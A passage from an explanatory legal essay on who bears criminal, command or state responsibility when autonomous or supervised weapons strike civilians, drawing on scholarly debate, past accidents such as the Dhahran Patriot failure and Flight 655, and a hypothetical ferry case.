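Knowledge is harder to define when a weapon strikes many times. At the 1 percent risk per strike used earlier, a commander who orders 500 strikes can be 99.3 percent sure that at least one will hit something civilian. This probably isn't knowledge in the criminal sense if each strike counts as a separate attack, because the commander expected each one to hit a military target. Someone who orders a long tunnel built may be just as sure that a worker will die, and nobody calls that murder. But the 99.3 percent figure could help prove recklessness if the commander ignored an easy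 way to reduce the risk.

According to Bo and colleagues, a person can't be criminally responsible for a weapon's behaviour if nobody could have foreseen it, so a prosecutor has to show that testing or training should have revealed the fault. Commanders may also assume that the people who built and tested the weapon did so in good faith. A commander who uses the weapon outside the conditions in its manual loses much of that protection, because a court can treat this as evidence that the commander knew the danger.

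Two further gaps in the law affect supervised weapons. Failing to take precautions isn't a war crime by itself, but it can help prove that a commander meant to hit civilians. The law is also unsettled on whether someone who fails to stop an unlawful attack commits the same crime as someone who launches it. Protocol I requires states to repress grave breaches that result from a failure to act, but the delegates who drafted the Rome Statute couldn't agree on a general rule. An operator who sees the weapon turn towards civilians and deliberately doesn't intervene might therefore be guilty in one country and not in another.

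### Command responsibility

Command responsibility is attractive to lawyers who worry about these gaps because, under the Rome Statute, negligence can be enough. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, list its three elements:

- A superior has effective control over a subordinate.
- The superior knew, or should have known, that the subordinate was about to commit a crime or had committed one.
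- The superior failed to take necessary and reasonable steps to prevent the crime, punish it or report it.

The tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda used a narrower test for knowledge, the second element. They required the superior to have had some information that gave notice of the crimes. The "should have known" test in the Rome Statute requires commanders to seek out such information. The statute also requires the crime to result from the superior's failure to exercise proper control, but ICC judges have disagreed about how strong that link must be.

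Command responsibility applies as usual when a soldier deliberately sends a loitering munition at civilians and the commander, who could have prevented it, does nothing. It is harder to apply when the weapon's own targeting error causes the strike, because there may be no human subordinate who has committed a crime.

Buchan and Tsagourias try to solve this by treating the weapon as the subordinate. They write about cyber weapons, but their reasoning could extend to a gun or a drone. A commander can give the weapon orders, limit where it operates, monitor it and withdraw it, much as with a soldier. They admit that a weapon isn't a moral agent and can't be guilty, but argue that the doctrine requires only a wrongful act. They compare the weapon to a mentally impaired soldier who kills civilians. The soldier may have an excuse, but a commander who could have prevented the killing is still liable.

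Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, argues that a commander's power to limit, replace or withdraw a weapon doesn't make it a subordinate, because commands have that power over every kind of weapon, including rifles. Several signs of control that the ICC has used, such as the power to promote or discipline, make sense only for people. A commander can't teach a weapon common sense or deter it with the threat of punishment. Spadaro also argues that a subordinate is punishable only if they committed a complete crime, including the guilty state of mind, so treating the operator as the subordinate doesn't help establish the commander's liability if the operator made an honest mistake.

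Much of this dispute depends on what the commander is guilty of. Buchan and Tsagourias see command responsibility as an offence of neglecting one's own duty, so the subordinate's state of mind matters less. Spadaro cites a legal commentary which concludes that most scholars and judges hold the superior responsible for the subordinate's crime itself. That view requires an underlying crime, and it is hard to see how a malfunctioning gun could commit one. The comparison with a mentally impaired soldier is also weak, because he is still a person under military authority.

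Even if courts accepted the weapon as a subordinate, command responsibility would help least in the cases people most want it to cover. Buchan and Tsagourias concede that effective control becomes doubtful when a weapon acts too fast to supervise or can't communicate. A ship's crew supervises its defensive gun closely, but nobody has comparable control over a Harpy after launch. Buchan and Tsagourias reply that a reasonable commander wouldn't deploy a weapon whose behavior they couldn't control or predict. If so, the fault lies in the decision to launch, and a prosecutor could examine that decision without calling the weapon a subordinate.

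Their account of what a commander should know is useful either way. Commanders can't plead ignorance of the technology or accept the weapon's reports without question. They should install any available update that would help the weapon tell civilian objects from military ones, and block automatic updates that might make it less able to comply with the law. They should also act on warnings from exercises, technical reports and even the press. Spadaro agrees that the doctrine helps to define a superior's duty to supervise.

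### Adapting the doctrine

In *Command Responsibility*, Miller, a US Army lawyer, uses the doctrine of that name to work out how much control a commander needs over an autonomous weapon. The commander must understand what the weapon can do, be able to limit when and where it operates, and be able to find out why it did something unexpected.

He compares a malfunction to an error that makes a satellite-guided bomb hit a house. The first such accident is probably not a violation if the commander had good reason to trust the bomb. But the commander then has to investigate or report the fault, and could be criminally liable for continuing to use such bombs without doing so. Michael Meier, a US Army legal adviser whom Miller interviewed, says the outcome depends on whether "the commander's confidence in the system is reasonable".

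This fits the Patriot case well, because nobody told the units in Kuwait about the false tracks seen in Jordan. It also exposes a weakness in Miller's argument that a failure is unforeseeable only the first time, since a commander in another unit may never hear about the first failure. A weapon can also fail in many ways, and a commander who knows about an error with fishing boats may not foresee one with ambulances.

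The legal basis for command responsibility is also less secure. If the first strike was only an accident, there was no crime for the commander to punish. A commander who knows about the fault and carries on may be reckless, but that would be the commander's own crime, not command responsibility.

Jenks and Roff argue in *AI Enabled Weapons* that commanders cannot meet the "should have known" test when AI systems carry out many tasks at once. They would ask instead whether the commander acted reasonably. For this test to work, armed forces would have to train commanders widely enough that peers could recognise what a reasonable commander would do. If officials had approved the weapon and a violation was objectively foreseeable, those officials would face criminal liability instead of the commander.

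The change in the test may be smaller than it sounds, because Buchan and Tsagourias already read "should have known" as what a reasonable commander would have known. Moving liability to officials would change more. It would give them a strong reason to test properly, but also a reason to protect themselves by filling the manual with warnings. If the manual warns against use near fishing boats or airports, or in fog or heavy rain, the officials can say they foresaw every problem, but the commander has a weapon with hardly any approved use.

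Liability also shouldn't pass entirely from commanders to officials, or the reverse. If officials approve a gun with a known fault, and a commander who has read about the fault uses it anyway, both have contributed to any deaths the fault causes. Clearing the commander because the officials could foresee those deaths would be hard to justify.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known case for a responsibility gap in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that a war can be just only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it. He thought it unfair to hold programmers responsible for choices that a truly autonomous machine makes later, especially if they disclosed its limits. Commanders don't control those choices, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

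Human Rights Watch's 2015 report *Mind the Gap* argued that prosecutors would struggle to convict commanders, whether for their own crimes or under command responsibility, and that victims would face great obstacles in suing manufacturers. In a 2023 article on the idea of "the human" in criticism of autonomous weapons, Kevin Jon Heller replied that the problem is overstated.

Sparrow's argument is strongest for machines whose behavior nobody can predict. It is weaker for Phalanx, which follows parameters that people set, because a commander who switches it on beside a busy shipping lane can fairly be held responsible for that choice.

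A comparison with ordinary weapons also supports Heller. The guided bomb in Miller's example might kill a family without anyone committing a crime, and people decided to fire at Flight 655. An honest mistake about a target isn't usually a war crime, whether a person or a machine makes it.

Autonomy could still widen the responsibility gap. Suppose soldiers would make 20 wrong strikes in a campaign, and prosecutors could prove recklessness in five. An autonomous weapon makes eight wrong strikes, all caused by faults that nobody foresaw. Fewer people die, but no court can convict anyone. Someone who cares mainly about saving lives would prefer the weapon, while Sparrow's argument would still be a reason against using it. Better evidence about error rates wouldn't settle that disagreement.

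### The people who test and the people who operate

Corn (2016), in *Autonomous weapons systems*, approaches the problem through procurement. He points out that soldiers are also "autonomous" in a sense, because no training can prepare them for every situation. Armed forces still send them into combat because training and responsible command give enough confidence that they will obey the law. Corn would allow an autonomous weapon into service only when tests justify at least similar confidence.

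A field commander can train and discipline soldiers but has to take much of a weapon's behaviour on trust. The people who test and approve the weapon should therefore bear more of the responsibility. They can see results from thousands of trials, whereas a ship's captain may see it fire only a few times.

Responsibility can't rest on testing alone, however. Corn considers Phalanx acceptable even though it can't tell friend from foe, because it fires at fast, low objects at sea, where a mistake is unlikely. But the likelihood of a mistake depends on where and when the crew uses it. The Phalanx on USS Jarrett hit the Missouri because it fired at chaff that the Missouri had released.

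It is also hard to hold testers and developers criminally liable. According to Bo and colleagues, the Rome Statute makes a person liable for helping with a crime only if they acted "for the purpose of facilitating" it. Someone who skips a test to meet a deadline doesn't have that purpose. The work may also have taken place years before the war, which makes it harder to prove the link to the conflict that the law requires. Most states would need disciplinary rules or a new offence to punish careless approval.

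In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared operators of automated systems to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. When such a system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human, even one who had little control over it, and this protects the technology's reputation. One of her cases was Air France 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the crew mishandled the aircraft. Many accounts focused more on the pilots' errors than on how automation had shaped their task.

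Sparrow feared that nobody would be responsible, while Elish feared that the wrong person would be blamed. Both can happen in the same case if a prosecutor finds that nobody had the mental state required for a crime, but the armed forces reprimand the operator for failing to press a button in time.

### What the state answers for

State responsibility avoids some of these problems because it doesn't require one guilty person. Bo and colleagues explain that a state is responsible for its armed forces' acts and omissions under any rule of humanitarian law, including rules whose breach isn't a war crime. If a tester, a trainer and a captain each made a small error, a claim against the state can cover all three errors.

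A private manufacturer's conduct counts as the state's only if the state directed or controlled it, or later adopted it as its own. But a state that bought the weapon without a proper legal review has breached its own duty.

The law is unsettled on when an unintended strike is a breach and when it is only an accident. States must train their forces in the law of war, but they break this duty only if they don't make a reasonable effort. Other states rarely bring a claim over poor training alone, because it harms no other state until something goes wrong. States also don't have to publish their weapon reviews, so victims may be unable to prove what officials knew.

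### Three versions of the ferry case

In the ferry case, a ferry enters the defended sector 40 minutes after a warship's commander activates a defensive mode. Suppose the ship's gun then hits the ferry and kills passengers. The table shows the likely result in three versions of this case.

| | The commander ignored a warning | The operator was untrained | Nobody foresaw the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
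| Commander's own crime | Possible if the law covers recklessness | Possible only if the commander knew of the danger | No |
| Command responsibility | Adds little | Probably fails | Fails |
| Discipline | Very likely for the commander | Likely for whoever assigned or certified the operator | Unlikely |
| State responsibility | Strong claim | Strong claim | Uncertain |

In the first version, a lookout reports the ferry while no missile is in sight. The crew could block fire in its direction, but the commander tells them to leave the mode as it is. The commander doesn't want to hit the ferry and isn't practically certain that it will be hit, so recklessness best describes the commander's state of mind. The ICC might not be able to convict for recklessness. Because the ferry is at sea, a prosecutor would probably have to rely on customary or national law instead of Protocol I. Command responsibility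 adds little because the decision is the commander's own.

In the second version, the operator assigned to watch shipping has trained only on air tracks and mistakes the ferry for radar clutter. The operator has committed no war crime, so the commander cannot be held responsible for a subordinate's crime. If the commander knew about the missing training and the danger it created, the commander could face a charge of recklessness. If the operator had a false certificate, the commander could reasonably have relied on it, and the person who signed it has more to explain than the commander does. Punishing only the operator would be a clear example of what Elish describes.

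In the third version, the crew blocks fire in the ferry's direction, but the block fails because of a software fault that appears only after the system has run for a long time. No reasonable test had revealed the fault. Nobody is criminally liable, although the state may choose to pay the families.

A similar fault occurred in 1991, when a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to engage an Iraqi missile that killed 28 US soldiers. A timing error in its software had grown during about 100 hours of continuous running. Israel had already reported the problem, and the Army had warned units about "very long run times" without telling them how long was too long. The crew couldn't have been expected to know the limit, but other people knew enough to give a clearer warning. An investigator in the third version should therefore ask who besides the ship's crew could have foreseen the fault.

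After the accident, the commander still has to report the fault and keep the weapon out of autonomous mode until someone understands what went wrong. If a sister ship kills more people the following week because headquarters didn't pass on the warning, headquarters can't claim that nobody foresaw the danger.

### What happened after past accidents

The military has rarely punished people for shooting down the wrong aircraft. Central Command found that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado wasn't negligent, and public accounts of the two 2003 shootdowns mention no court martial.

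The United States disciplined nobody for shooting down Flight 655. The captain of the Vincennes, Will Rogers, stayed in command until 1989 and later received a medal for his service in that post. Families of the victims sued the US government and companies that helped build Aegis, but a US appeals court rejected the claims in 1992 because they arose from combat. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice, and the two governments settled in 1996. The United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million without admitting liability.

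The Navy acted much more severely after the destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with a container ship off Japan in June 2017. Seven sailors died. The captain, Commander Bryce Benson, was asleep in his cabin, but the Navy removed him from command, together with his deputy and the ship's senior enlisted sailor. It later announced charges against Benson and three junior officers, including negligent homicide. It dropped the homicide charges, and the officer in charge on the bridge pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. In 2019 the Navy dropped its remaining case against Benson, and the Navy Secretary censured him.

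The captain of the Fitzgerald was in much the same position as a commander whose crew supervises an autonomous mode, although no weapon was involved. He wasn't on the bridge, but he was still answerable for how he had prepared the people on watch. He lost his command even though the criminal case against him was dropped.

These cases are too few to show why the results differed. The Fitzgerald collision happened in peacetime and killed American sailors, while the shootdowns happened during fighting, when investigators tend to be more forgiving of mistakes. A commander whose weapon hits a ferry in wartime may be treated more like Rogers than Benson. The Fogarty report's focus on the captain shows that Elish's concern also applies to people who escape punishment.

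### What the records would have to show

All these judgements depend on evidence of what people knew and could do at the time.

| What investigators need to know | Useful record | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Who activated the mode, and within what limits | Settings, times and software version | Why they chose those limits |
| What the commander knew | The written permission, reports from the watch, test results sent to the ship | Whether the commander read or understood them |
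| Whether the operator could have stopped the attack | A replay of the display, with alerts and control inputs | What the operator noticed |
| Whether the operator was competent | The failures practised, with scores and dates | How tired the operator was that night |
| Whether anyone could have foreseen the fault | Earlier incidents, test reports and warnings to other units | Faults that people saw but didn't report |

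Whether the operator is at fault depends heavily on timing. In the earlier example of a diving munition, an operator who was already watching needed 16 seconds to stop the attack. If the log shows 10 seconds between the first visible sign and the strike, the operator had no fair chance to stop it, while a gap of 40 seconds would call for an explanation. But if the display and weapon clocks differ by 30 seconds, the log could support either conclusion, so the crew should synchronise them before switching on autonomous mode.

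A training certificate alone proves little. The record should show whether the operator had practised stopping this kind of error, on this version of the software, and how recently. If the operator had never seen such a case, responsibility is more likely to lie with the people who designed the course or accepted the certificate. The record can also be used against an operator whose only training on the fault was a single slide, so investigators should check whether the training was good enough to change what a person does under pressure.

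Britain and the United States have both argued that autonomous weapons could make accountability easier, because the systems can record their own actions. Bo and colleagues think this is possible but warn that with machine learning, investigators may have the input and the output but no clear explanation of how one led to the other. Miller thinks commanders may have to restrict or stop using a weapon if nobody can explain its mistakes.

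The type of investigation also affects the findings. Criminal investigators look for a guilty person, while safety investigators look for a technical cause. Bo and colleagues recommend routine administrative investigations as well, because many failures will come from several small breaches of duty that aren't crimes. Witnesses may speak more freely if what they tell a safety inquiry can't be used to punish them, but victims then have reason to fear that the armed forces are protecting their own. Giving outside investigators access to the original logs would ease some of that fear, though states are often unwilling to share them.
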